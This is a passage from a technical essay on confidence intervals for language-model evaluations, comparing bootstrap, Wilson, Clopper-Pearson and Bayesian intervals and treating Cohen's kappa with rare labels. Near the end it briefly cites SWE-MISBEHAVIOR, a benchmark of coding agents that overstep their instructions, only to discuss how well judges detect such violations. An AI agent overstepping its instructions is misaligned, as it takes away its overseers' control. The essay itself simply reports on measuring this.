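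The job site Indeed replied to Miller on its engineering blog in July 2026. It partly agrees with him and recommends both methods, but strongly prefers the bootstrap for anyone who wants a single method for many kinds of evaluation. Indeed finds that the complicated cases are common, including metrics with no convenient formula, skewed quantities such as mean latency or cost, and comparisons of two models whose outputs are not numbers. Its main argument is that the bootstrap saves work, because a new metric or a new way of collecting data may need a new formula, while the bootstrap code stays the same.

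In Indeed's own simulations, the bootstrap interval for Cohen's kappa was about as accurate as a normal approximation based on a standard error that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt derived in 1969. The simulated model assigned four labels and was right 70% of the time. Each setting had 2,000 trials, with 5,000 resamples per trial.

| Items | Bootstrap coverage | Bootstrap width | Formula coverage | Formula width |
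|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.9% | 0.2400 | 94.6% | 0.2396 |
| 200 | 94.9% | 0.1702 | 95.0% | 0.1702 |
| 400 | 94.5% | 0.1203 | 94.4% | 0.1204 |

The simulation error in each coverage figure is about half a percentage point, so the table gives no reason to prefer either method. The bootstrap doesn't require deriving a formula, though. The kappa formula assumes that the model answers each item once, and we know of no clean extension to several answers per item. The bootstrap handles that case by resampling items together with all their answers.

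Skew is a weaker reason to use the bootstrap than Indeed suggests. Hesterberg calculated that the percentile interval makes only about a third of the correction that skewed data require. For samples of 34 or fewer from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the percentile interval is less accurate than the ordinary t interval, a formula interval that allows for an estimated standard deviation. He thinks the usual advice to use the bootstrap for small samples and formulas for large ones is backwards.

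Bowyer and colleagues object to normal approximations when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They also found that bootstrap intervals performed poorly on small tests, and they recommend other formula intervals and Bayesian ones. This does not contradict Indeed's results, which start at 100 items and fix accuracy at 70%, a setting that is easy for both methods. Bowyer and colleagues also object that the central limit theorem does not apply to metrics that are not simple averages. The plain standard error formula does not cover such metrics, but statisticians can derive large-sample approximations for them, as Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt did for kappa.

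Both methods can be misapplied. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even on questions that earn partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. Resampling the per-question scores would have avoided that error. But calling SciPy's bootstrap function with its default settings can accidentally separate truths from predictions, an error that can't happen with the accuracy formula.

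For one accuracy on independent items, a formula is the better choice because it can be computed exactly and gives everyone the same answer. The bootstrap is worth the extra computation for ratios with a varying denominator, kappa, differences between models and clustered results. Anglin likewise finds it most attractive where no standard error formula is readily available. Software can make this choice automatically. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes an evaluation framework that offers bootstrap intervals alongside the Wilson interval, a formula interval for proportions that behaves better near 0 and 1.

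### How many resamples to draw

The number of resamples controls only how closely two runs on the same data agree. In their 1993 textbook, Efron and Tibshirani suggested 200 resamples, or even 25, for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. They reasoned that resampling noise adds little to the much larger uncertainty from having a limited sample.

Hesterberg objects that computers have become much faster since then, and that two people who analyse the same data should not get noticeably different answers. He therefore takes the data as given and looks only at the resampling noise. Suppose an evaluator wants the resampled tail beyond an end of the interval to lie between 2.25% and 2.75%, within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, in 95% of runs. The tail share from r resamples has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 / r), by the formula for a proportion, which gives the condition

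1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / r) ≤ 0.0025, so r ≥ 14,982

Hesterberg rounds this to 15,000. He recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and more when a result is borderline. About 5,000 are enough if the evaluator uses the bootstrap only to estimate a standard error for a formula interval, because a standard deviation depends on all the stored values, not just the extreme ones.

By the same formula, the tail that should hold 2.5% will hold between about 1.5% and 3.5% in 95% of runs with 1,000 resamples, and between 2.2% and 2.8% with 10,000. On the invented 60 items, using 1,000 resamples would raise the upper end for directional accuracy from 0.833 to 0.850 for more than a third of seeds, and the lower end from 0.617 to 0.633 for about one seed in nine. With 10,000, the lower end is stable. Kappa can take many more values than accuracy, so its interval shifts gradually. Each end typically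 moves by about 0.008 between runs of 1,000 resamples and by about 0.002 between runs of 10,000.

With few resamples, intervals that come out too short roughly balance those that come out too long, so the method is no less trustworthy on average. Hesterberg compares this to tossing a coin to choose between a 94% interval and a 96% one. The overall coverage may be right, but the endpoints depend partly on chance.

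The number of resamples varies in practice. Mitra's framework draws 1,000 by default, while *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) used 1,000 to measure how much accuracy small language models lose when the instruction is moved away from the input. It reports intervals to three decimal places, such as 0.422 to 0.519 around a loss of 0.471 for one model sorting news articles by topic. With 1,000 resamples, the ends of that interval would shift by about 0.002 under another seed, so the third decimal is not reliable. This doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because even the smallest loss on the two short-text classification tasks has an interval starting at 0.034.

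Scoring 10,000 resamples of 60 stored answers takes a computer seconds at most and needs no further calls to the model, so there is little reason to use fewer. Resampling very large data sets can take a lot of computation. Hesterberg describes a method from Google for data spread over thousands of machines. The number of times each observation appears in an ordinary resample nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so each machine can draw the counts for its own data, and the full resample never has to be assembled in one place.

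An evaluator can also measure the resampling noise by bootstrapping the stored results. The evaluator draws 10,000 values with replacement from the 10,000 stored scores, takes their 97.5th percentile, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of those percentiles is the standard error of the interval's upper end. Hesterberg did this for the mean of 23 telephone repair times, whose interval was 10.09 to 25.40 hours. The standard error from resampling alone was 0.066 for the lower end and 0.141 for the upper end, which is harder to estimate because it lies in the longer tail.

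### Percentiles, seeds and changes of scale

Software packages define the 2.5th percentile of a list in slightly different ways. Anglin's description is the simplest, with the interval running from the 25th to the 975th of 1,000 sorted values. This leaves 24 values below the interval and 25 above it. With 999 values, the same positions leave 24 on each side, which is one reason some software draws 999 or 9,999 resamples. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, gave a theoretical basis for such choices. He studied the percentile-t interval, which divides the deviation in each resample by that resample's own standard error, and showed that its advantage in coverage holds for any number of resamples B, as long as the intended coverage is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). With B = 999 or 9,999, 95% meets this condition. A smaller B can still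 make the interval longer.

Most packages interpolate between neighbouring values in the sorted list. For 10,000 resamples, Hesterberg's R package puts the lower end at position 250.025, while NumPy by default puts it at position 250.975. The difference rarely matters with that many resamples. With accuracy on 60 items, interpolation can occasionally produce an end such as 0.834, which no model could score on the test. NumPy has settings that return a value from the list instead.

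Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce an interval exactly, but it doesn't make the interval more accurate. In the invented example, an evaluator could get an upper end of 0.833 or 0.850 by trying a few seeds, so the seed and the number of resamples should be set before anyone sees the results. If a conclusion changes with the seed, more resamples are needed. The code should set the seed once, before the loop. If it resets the seed inside the loop, every resample is the same and the interval shrinks to a single point, which usually isn't the observed score.

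An evaluator can convert a percentile interval, unlike a symmetric one, to another scale by converting its ends, provided the conversion preserves or reverses order. Directional accuracy of 0.617 to 0.833 is also an error rate of 0.167 to 0.383. The 44 right and 16 wrong answers give odds of 2.75, with an interval of 1.61 to 5. Prevalence-adjusted kappa for three labels is accuracy on a different scale, so its value of 0.600 has an interval of 0.425 to 0.750. The evaluator can't convert the accuracy interval into one for Cohen's kappa, which also depends on the label frequencies.

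Symmetric "plus or minus" intervals can give conflicting answers on different scales. In a study Hesterberg uses as an example, people with high blood pressure were about 2.1 times as likely to develop cardiovascular disease as people with low blood pressure. The symmetric interval for this ratio is 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 and so allows for no difference. The symmetric interval for the logarithm of the ratio is 0.227 to 1.256, which excludes 0, the logarithm of 1. An analyst could therefore choose the scale that gives the conclusion they prefer. The percentile interval for the ratio is 1.31 to 3.70, and taking logarithms of its ends gives the percentile interval for the logarithm, so the two scales agree.

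## Few items and scores near 0 or 100 per cent

A percentile interval reflects only the errors that appear in the sample. The 60 invented items include 16 wrong answers on direction, enough to bring the interval close to the formula interval. With only two or three errors the interval is too short, and with none it has zero width.

### A perfect score

Suppose a model answers all 20 items of a test correctly. Every resample then has 20 correct answers and a score of 1, so the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1. The Wald interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also has zero width, because the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0. Taken literally, these intervals mean that the model never makes a mistake on items of this kind, which 20 correct answers are not enough to establish.

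The failure comes from the plug-in principle, because when the data contain no errors, the estimated chance of an error is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this problem through clinical trials, drug surveillance and reliability engineering, and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that observing no events does not prove that the risk is zero.

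Accurate models often get perfect scores on short tests. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 20 out of 20 with probability 0.95^20 = 0.358, and the percentile interval is then [1, 1], which excludes 0.95. On other scores the interval nearly always contains 0.95, so its real coverage is about 64%. Anglin simulated this case and got a coverage of 0.66 for both the percentile and the Wald interval. With 10 items the model gets a perfect score 60% of the time, and the simulated coverage was 0.401 for the Wald interval and 0.381 for the percentile interval.

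Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals on real benchmarks too. One was a 20-question test in which models spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Another was the 2025 AIME II, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, where both the bootstrap and Wald intervals had zero width.

### One, two or three errors

If the model makes a few errors, the percentile interval has some width but is in the wrong place. Comparing it with the Wilson interval, whose formula appears later, shows how far off it is.

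| Right out of 20 | Percentile interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.839 to 1.000 |
| 19 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.764 to 0.991 |
| 18 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.699 to 0.972 |
| 17 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.640 to 0.948 |

All four percentile intervals extend to 1.00, although in three of the rows the model made at least one mistake, so its true accuracy can't be 100%. This happens because a resample often leaves out every error. With three errors in 20 items, 3.9% of resamples do so, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the top. The lower ends are also too high. In the three rows with mistakes, the upper end of the Wald interval goes past 100%.

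Coverage can also fall because scores on few items move in coarse steps. On 20 items, a score moves in steps of 5 percentage points, and so do the ends of the percentile interval. When the true accuracy lies just beyond one of those steps, the intervals from a set of likely scores barely miss it. The effect remains with 100 items, where the percentile interval's exact coverage is 93% at a true accuracy of 95.1% but 88% at 94.9%.

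In a large test, coverage depends mostly on the model's expected number of errors. The percentile interval covers the true rate 93% of the time when that number is slightly over 10, 87% when it is slightly over 5, and 80% when it is slightly over 3. A hundred items are therefore plenty for a model that is right 70% of the time but too few for one that is right 97% of the time.

Skewness adds to the problem. Scores near 100% can fall much further than they can rise, so their distribution has a long lower tail. A test with few of the items the model finds hard gives a score that is too high. It also gives resamples that vary too little, because there are few errors to redraw. The interval is therefore short when it should extend far below the score. Hesterberg points out that this is counterintuitive, because people tend to discount a few extreme values, but a good interval has to allow for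 extreme values that the sample missed.

The resulting errors mostly overstate performance. When Anglin's percentile intervals missed a high true rate, they usually lay entirely above it.

The effect of skewness on an interval fades slowly as the sample grows. Hesterberg sampled from an exponential distribution to find how many observations a 95% interval needs before it misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. The percentile interval needed 2,383 and the ordinary t interval about 5,000. A right-or-wrong score is about as skewed as his exponential data when the true rate is 85%, and twice as skewed at 95%. His criterion is strict, and total coverage gets close to 95% with far fewer observations, because extra misses on one side can be partly offset by fewer misses on the other.

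### Why partial-credit scores come out too narrow

Many evaluations score answers on a scale, such as 0 to 10. The spread of these scores is a separate unknown that must be estimated from the sample, and Hesterberg identifies two ways the percentile interval underestimates the resulting uncertainty.

The bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). Resampling treats the observed values as the whole population, so it measures their spread around the sample mean, which is always a little less than their spread around the true mean. The usual formula for the standard deviation corrects for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. In Hesterberg's example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of television. The bootstrap standard error of the mean was 0.416 minutes, while the corrected formula gave 0.441.

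The percentile interval also doesn't account for error in the estimated spread. A t interval does, by replacing the 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.26 for ten observations. Hesterberg tabulates both effects, along with how often the percentile interval misses on each side for normally distributed scores, where the intended rate is 2.5%.

| Items | Standard error too small by a factor of | 1.96 relative to the t multiplier | Misses on each side | Percentile that corrects for both |
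|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% | 1.59 |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% | 2.03 |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 2.8% | 2.26 |

With ten items, a nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval covers the true score about 90% of the time. Hesterberg therefore calls it backwards to save the bootstrap for small samples, where the percentile interval lacks the t interval's corrections.

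His remedy, the expanded percentile interval, keeps the resamples and reads off more extreme percentiles. The lower percentile is

α′/2 = Φ( −√(n/(n − 1)) × t )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the multiplier of the t interval for n observations. For ten items this gives 0.0086, so the interval runs from the 0.86th to the 99.14th percentile of the stored scores instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. In his simulations the expanded interval had much better coverage in small samples, though still poor coverage with five observations. For exponential data it beat the t interval from seven observations upwards. It can't repair a zero-width interval, because when every stored score is 1, every percentile is 1 too.

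Bootstrap intervals can be much too narrow when an evaluator resamples within groups, because the bias then depends on the size of each group instead of the total. Hesterberg describes a British government survey on welfare fraud that had only two people in each group, so its bootstrap standard errors were about 29% too small (a factor of √(1/2)). For a mean, drawing n − 1 items from each group of n removes this bias.

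For right-or-wrong scores Hesterberg keeps the 1.96, because the true rate determines the variance and there is no second unknown.

With more items, the percentile interval does well on partial-credit scores. Soboroff, in *Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures* (2014), tested it on search systems' results from eight collections with 50 to 150 search topics each. He treated each system's observed scores as the population, drew samples from them and counted how often the intervals contained the known average. Coverage averaged between 0.94 and 0.95 for the percentile, BCa and t intervals, and he recommends the percentile interval as equivalent to the t interval. This is a fairly easy test, since the samples can contain only scores that the system had already produced. Even so, coverage fell sharply for systems that scored zero on most topics. Samples of their scores often contained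 only zeros, and the interval again had no length.

### Wilson and the other formula intervals

For a proportion, a short formula avoids most of this. The Wald interval puts the observed score into the standard error, which is why the standard error vanishes at a perfect score. The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 uses the standard error that each candidate true rate would imply. It consists of every rate p for which the observed score p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

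|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p)/n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 20 out of 20, the condition reduces to 1 − p = 3.84p/20, which gives p = 0.839. If the true accuracy were 83.9%, the standard error would be 8.2 points and a perfect score would be 1.96 standard errors above the true accuracy. For the score of 44 out of 60 on direction, the formula gives [0.610, 0.829].

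The Wilson interval is centered on the score after adding 1.92 right and 1.92 wrong answers, rather than on the observed score. For 44 out of 60, the center is 45.92/63.84 = 0.719. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull simplified this in 1998 by adding two right and two wrong answers and then computing the Wald interval. For 20 out of 20, this means using 22 out of 24, which gives 0.806 to 1.027, with the upper end then cut to 1.

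The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For a perfect score on 20 items, solving p^20 = 0.025 gives a lower end of 0.832. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. The coverage is usually above 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary.

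The Wilson interval is now a common default for language-model evaluations. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses it instead of Wald because several of its proportions lie close to 0 or 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compared methods by an interval score, which penalizes both width and failure to contain the true value. The Wilson and Bayesian Jeffreys intervals did best on right-or-wrong data. The paper's software uses Wilson for consistency with its other frequentist methods. For numeric scores, it uses a t interval on a transformed scale and switches to Clopper-Pearson whenever the width would be zero.

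### Directional accuracy and its subsets

Once the evaluator has fixed the mapping and the set of items, collapsed directional accuracy is a simple proportion, so the Wilson interval applies to it as it does to accuracy on the original five labels.

The interval for a score on a subset should be based on the size of that subset. Anglin makes this point about recall, the share of truly positive cases that a classifier finds, where n is the number of positive cases, not the number of labelled texts. The table gives Wilson intervals for four scores from the invented data.

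| Score | Right | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 44 of 60 | 0.610 to 0.829 |
| Ground truth is a change | 40 of 50 | 0.670 to 0.888 |
| Ground truth and prediction are both changes | 40 of 43 | 0.814 to 0.976 |
| Exact label, ground truth "strong decrease" | 2 of 6 | 0.097 to 0.700 |

The score in the third row is based on only three errors, and its percentile interval is about 0.84 to 1.00. This range includes the score of a model that never reverses a direction. The last row comes from a test of 60 items, but only six of them bear on that row's question.

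Bowyer and colleagues point out that large benchmarks can also have few items in each sub-task. When they wrote, FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They argue that sub-tasks are too different to count as one independent sample, so each needs its own interval, and that the size of the whole benchmark does not make those intervals reliable.

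### Three runs per task

Repeated attempts at one task can also be a very small sample. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. It describes three attempts per configuration (a task with a particular set of data and starting screen) as typical in this field. The Wald interval contains only 0 if an agent fails all three attempts, and only 1 if it succeeds in all three.

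In one study, about 68% of roughly 19,500 configurations had a success rate of 0 and 32% had a rate of 1. The study simulated realistic conditions by replacing each observed rate with a plausible true rate, drawn from a distribution that accounts for chance in the observed result, and then generating new attempts at the drawn rates. For zero successes in three attempts, the drawn rates average 0.125. The Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%.

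The Wilson figure is an average over true rates that are mostly close to 0 or 1. At a true rate of exactly 0.95, the interval contains that rate only when all three attempts succeed, which happens 86% of the time. The intervals are also very wide. After three failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.56, so three attempts give little information about any single configuration.

### What a run without errors can show

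When a model makes no errors, the useful quantity is the highest error rate that the result still allows. If the true error rate is u, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model answers every item correctly, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is 13.9% for 20 items and 4.9% for 60. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, which gives 15% and 5%. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, 16.8% for 20 items, so a report should state which method it uses.

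| Error rate to rule out | Items needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

The last figure comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which calculates an upper limit on how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags a human author. The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose the number of documents beforehand. An evaluator who keeps testing until the result looks good needs a different method. The calculation also assumes that the documents are independent, which is false if several have the same author or were built from the same prompt.

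The same arithmetic applies near 0 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. In one setting, the sample contained no harmful answers, so the lower end of the interval was 0. The paper counts this as a weakness of the method, because its aim is to put a lower limit on the risk as well as an upper one. But a lower end of 0 is valid, and no formula can produce a positive lower limit from a sample with no events unless it uses other information.

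### Adding pseudo-observations to the bootstrap

Wilson and its relatives work only for proportions. For other metrics, Anglin proposes a bootstrap that borrows the idea of Agresti and Coull. The evaluator adds λ invented right answers and λ invented wrong ones to the data before resampling:

x_aug = { x₁, …, xₙ, 1 (λ times), 0 (λ times) }

Each resample then draws n + 2λ values from this longer list, and the interval runs between the usual percentiles. Anglin calls this a pseudo-count regularized bootstrap and recommends λ = 1. With 20 out of 20, the list holds 21 right answers and one wrong one. The wrong answer turns up in about 64% of resamples, often more than once, and the interval is 0.864 to 1. The score to report is still the original 20 out of 20.

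The table compares the methods on the two invented results. The last column gives each method's exact coverage with 20 items and a true accuracy of 95%.

| Method | 20 of 20 | 44 of 60 | Coverage, 20 items, true rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.621 to 0.845 | 0.64 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.617 to 0.833 | 0.64 |
| Wilson | 0.839 to 1.000 | 0.610 to 0.829 | 0.92 |
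| Agresti-Coull | 0.806 to 1.000 | 0.609 to 0.829 | 0.98 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.832 to 1.000 | 0.603 to 0.839 | 0.98 |
| Bootstrap with λ = 1 | 0.864 to 1.000 | 0.613 to 0.839 | above 0.99 |

On 44 out of 60 the methods differ by less than two percentage points at either end, and the choice hardly matters.

Anglin tested these methods and the BCa interval, which shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness, on simulated right-or-wrong results. The true rates were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the number of items ranged from 10 to 250, and each bootstrap interval used 2,000 resamples. With fewer than 50 items, the Wald interval did badly at every true rate. Its coverage was about 0.925 even at true rates of 0.5 to 0.7, and at high rates it was often under 0.90 and sometimes 0.60 or less. The percentile bootstrap was just as erratic, and at a true rate of 0.95 it rarely reached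 its intended coverage at any number of items tested.

BCa did better and was reliable with more than 50 items and a true rate below 0.9, but it fell short with fewer than 50 items at a true rate of 0.9 and with fewer than 75 at 0.95. Like the expanded percentile interval, it fails on a perfect score because all the stored scores are equal.

The three formula intervals performed well. Clopper-Pearson's coverage was 0.95 or higher almost everywhere, Agresti-Coull's never fell below 0.925, and Wilson's was usually within 0.025 of the target. Wilson's lowest coverage, 0.89, occurred with 11 items and a true rate of 0.95. The Wilson interval for a score of 9 out of 11 ends at 0.949, just below that true rate, and scores of 9 or lower occur about 10% of the time. Anglin considers all three intervals reasonable and prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple.

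Anglin reports that the bootstrap with λ = 1 covered at least 0.95 in every condition, with intervals no wider than BCa's. An exact calculation gives a few exceptions, such as 0.92 with 17 items and a true rate of 0.9, but coverage falls far less than it does for the plain percentile interval. Adding two of each (λ = 2) overcorrects, so when the true rate is high, the intervals sit too low and miss it. The paper gives 0.25 as the lowest coverage for λ = 2, which looks like a misprint, since exact calculation with fewer than 50 items gives a low of about 0.82.

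### F1 with a rare label

The added observations matter most for metrics like F1, which combines two proportions with different denominators. Precision (P) is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, recall (R) is the share of truly positive cases that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). For these metrics, Anglin adds one observation to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives).

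In these simulations 10% of cases were positive, true precision and recall each ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and samples had 30 to 500 items. Each condition had 1,000 samples, each resampled 2,000 times. With 30 to 100 items, the plain percentile interval rarely reached even 0.90 coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was often still below 0.95. With the added counts, coverage was almost always at the intended level. Recall was estimated from the positive cases alone, which numbered about three in a sample of 30 and about ten in a sample of 100.

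### Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues object to normal approximations on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, but they give no exact cut-off because the number needed depends on the context and is hard to work out beforehand. The figures above on expected errors support this, since two models taking the same test can need very different numbers of items.

For a single accuracy they recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats every true accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s right answers out of n, the true accuracy has the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile, which one line of code can compute. For 20 right out of 20, the interval is 0.839 to 0.999.

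They extend this to F1 with a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta from two outcomes, right and wrong, to the four cells of the confusion matrix. The evaluator adds 1 to each cell count, draws 2,000 sets of cell probabilities from the Dirichlet with those parameters, computes F1 for each set, and takes the percentiles. This is nearly the same as Anglin's bootstrap with λ = 1, which also adds 1 to every cell but draws new counts instead of new probabilities. In their simulations, the Bayesian intervals for F1 had close to the intended coverage, while the plain bootstrap intervals had too little. When questions are grouped, or when two models answer the same questions, they draw candidate values from the prior and weight each by how probable it makes the observed data.

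The evidence for the Bayesian intervals is weaker than it looks, because the main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. This guarantees that a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, where the prior was wrong, but for these they claim only that Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation and often better. With 20 items and a true accuracy fixed at 0.95, the Bayesian interval covers the true value 92% of the time, the same as the Wilson interval.

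For a plain proportion, then, there is little to choose between them. The Bayesian interval is more useful for metrics without a good formula.

### Choosing a method by items and errors

In the rule below, "errors" means wrong answers or right answers, whichever are fewer, because a score of 2% causes the same problem as a score of 98%.

| Score | Items | Errors | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion right, including directional accuracy | Any | None | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson, with the highest error rate still possible |
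| Proportion right, including directional accuracy | Any | One or more | Wilson |
| F1 and similar metrics | Under 100 | Any | Bootstrap with one added count per cell, or the Dirichlet method |
| F1 and similar metrics | 100 or more | Under 10 | Bootstrap with one added count per cell, or the Dirichlet method |
| F1 and similar metrics | 100 or more | 10 or more | Percentile bootstrap is acceptable |
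| Average of partial-credit scores | Under about 35 | Not applicable | t interval or expanded percentile interval |
| Average of partial-credit scores | About 35 or more | Not applicable | Percentile bootstrap or t interval |

Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for any proportion where coverage must never drop below 95%, as in a safety claim. The limits of 100 items and 10 errors are rules of thumb, because coverage improves gradually. At ten expected errors, the percentile interval's coverage can still be two percentage points below 95%. The limit of 35 items comes from Hesterberg's exponential data. Partial-credit scores that are nearly all identical, such as mostly zeros with an occasional success, need more than 35.

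An evaluator learns the number of errors only after the run, and choosing a method then lets them pick the most flattering interval. For a proportion, committing to Wilson before the run has no downside, since it works for every row of the table that can apply to a proportion. For F1, committing to the added counts has almost no downside, because one extra observation per cell barely changes the interval in a large sample.

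## Intervals for Cohen's kappa

The Wilson interval does not work for Cohen's kappa, because kappa is a ratio, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), and the evaluator estimates the chance term p_e from the same items as the accuracy p_o. Kappa can't exceed 1, so when it is close to 1, its sampling distribution has a long lower tail and a symmetric interval can extend past 1. When one label dominates, 1 − p_e is small, and dividing by it magnifies the effect of the few items with other labels.

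### The large-sample standard error

Cohen published an incorrect standard error along with kappa in 1960. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) traced the mistake to contradictory assumptions, since Cohen had treated the label totals as fixed but let the cells of the table vary as if the totals were not fixed. In their numerical examples, the old formula gave standard errors that were too large. For 200 invented cases with a kappa of 0.429, it gave 0.062, while the corrected formula gave 0.054.

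The corrected formula is long when written in cell proportions, but it amounts to giving each item a value and taking the standard error of the mean of those values. For an item with a given true label and predicted label, the value is

v = [ match − (1 − κ)(c + r) ] / (1 − p_e)

where match is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't, c is the share of all predictions that carry the item's true label, and r is the share of all ground truths that carry its predicted label. The standard error of kappa is then the standard deviation of v divided by √n.

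In the merged table of 60 items, kappa is 0.553 and 1 − p_e is 0.596. For a "no change" item that the model got right, c is 11/60 and r is 10/60, so v = (1 − 0.447 × 0.350)/0.596 = 1.41. A correct "up" gets only 0.86, because "up" is common and a match on it is easier to get by chance. A "down" item that the model called "up" gets −0.60. The standard deviation over all 60 items is 0.698, so

SE = 0.698/√60 = 0.090

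and the 95% interval is 0.553 ± 1.96 × 0.090, or [0.376, 0.729].

The pair bootstrap gives nearly the same interval without a formula, with percentile limits of about 0.37 and 0.72. This interval is slightly lower than the formula interval because the resampled kappas average a little less than the observed kappa and have a slightly longer lower tail.

Fleiss and colleagues give a second standard error, for testing whether the true kappa is 0. It assumes no agreement beyond chance, so it doesn't belong in a confidence interval around a kappa of 0.553. Using it there by mistake would do little harm on these data, since it gives 0.095, but it can do a lot of harm with several raters, as the simulations below show.

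### Rare labels

If m of n items have some feature, a resample of n draws contains none of them with probability (1 − m/n)^n. This is close to e^−m whatever the size of the test, or about 37% for one item, 14% for two, 5% for three and 2% for four. When three or fewer items have a feature that matters to the metric, more than 2.5% of resamples lack it, and those resamples can determine one end of the 95% percentile interval.

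In the skewed test described earlier, the model and the ground truth agreed on A for 88 items and on B for 2, with 5 errors each way. Write a and d for the numbers of agreed A and agreed B items, and b and c for the two kinds of error. For two labels, kappa is

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [ (a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d) ]

If a resample contains no agreed B items, d is 0 and the numerator is −2bc, so kappa is 0 or negative. This happens in 0.98^100 ≈ 13% of resamples. The table gives the probability of each number of agreed B items and the resulting kappa if the resample still has five errors of each kind.

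| Agreed B items in the resample | Share of resamples | Kappa with 5 errors each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.39 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 0.44 or higher |

The percentile interval for kappa is about −0.06 to 0.55, even though accuracy on the same test is 90%. The formula gives a similar interval, −0.09 to 0.56. The intervals are wide because only two agreed B items account for about three quarters of the variance, while the 88 agreed A items account for almost none.

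If the data contain no items that both raters labeled B, every resample has a kappa of 0 or less, so the whole percentile interval lies at or below 0. This is analogous to the zero-width interval that the bootstrap gives when all scores are identical.

*From Judgments to Issues* reports results that fit such a table. Two annotators rated the form of 28 legal issue summaries. Their ratings matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11. This would happen if both gave the common rating to 22 summaries, one alone gave the rarer rating to four, and the other alone gave it to two. If that is the table, no resample of those 28 summaries could produce a positive kappa, even though the annotators might well agree on the rarer rating in a larger sample.

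*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, compared language models used as judges with human annotators. For Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.85 on one type of violation, 0.37 on another, and −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the low values to the prevalence paradox, in which a few disagreements on rare cases mechanically deflate kappa. This is partly right, but a slightly negative kappa on a rare label nearly always means that the judge and the human never flagged the same case, which would be a serious failing in a judge meant to find violations. With so few violations, the data cannot distinguish a judge that generally misses them from one that missed two or three by chance. The paper's average kappa of 0.30 for this judge gives the two rare types the same weight as the other two.

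### Resamples with a single label

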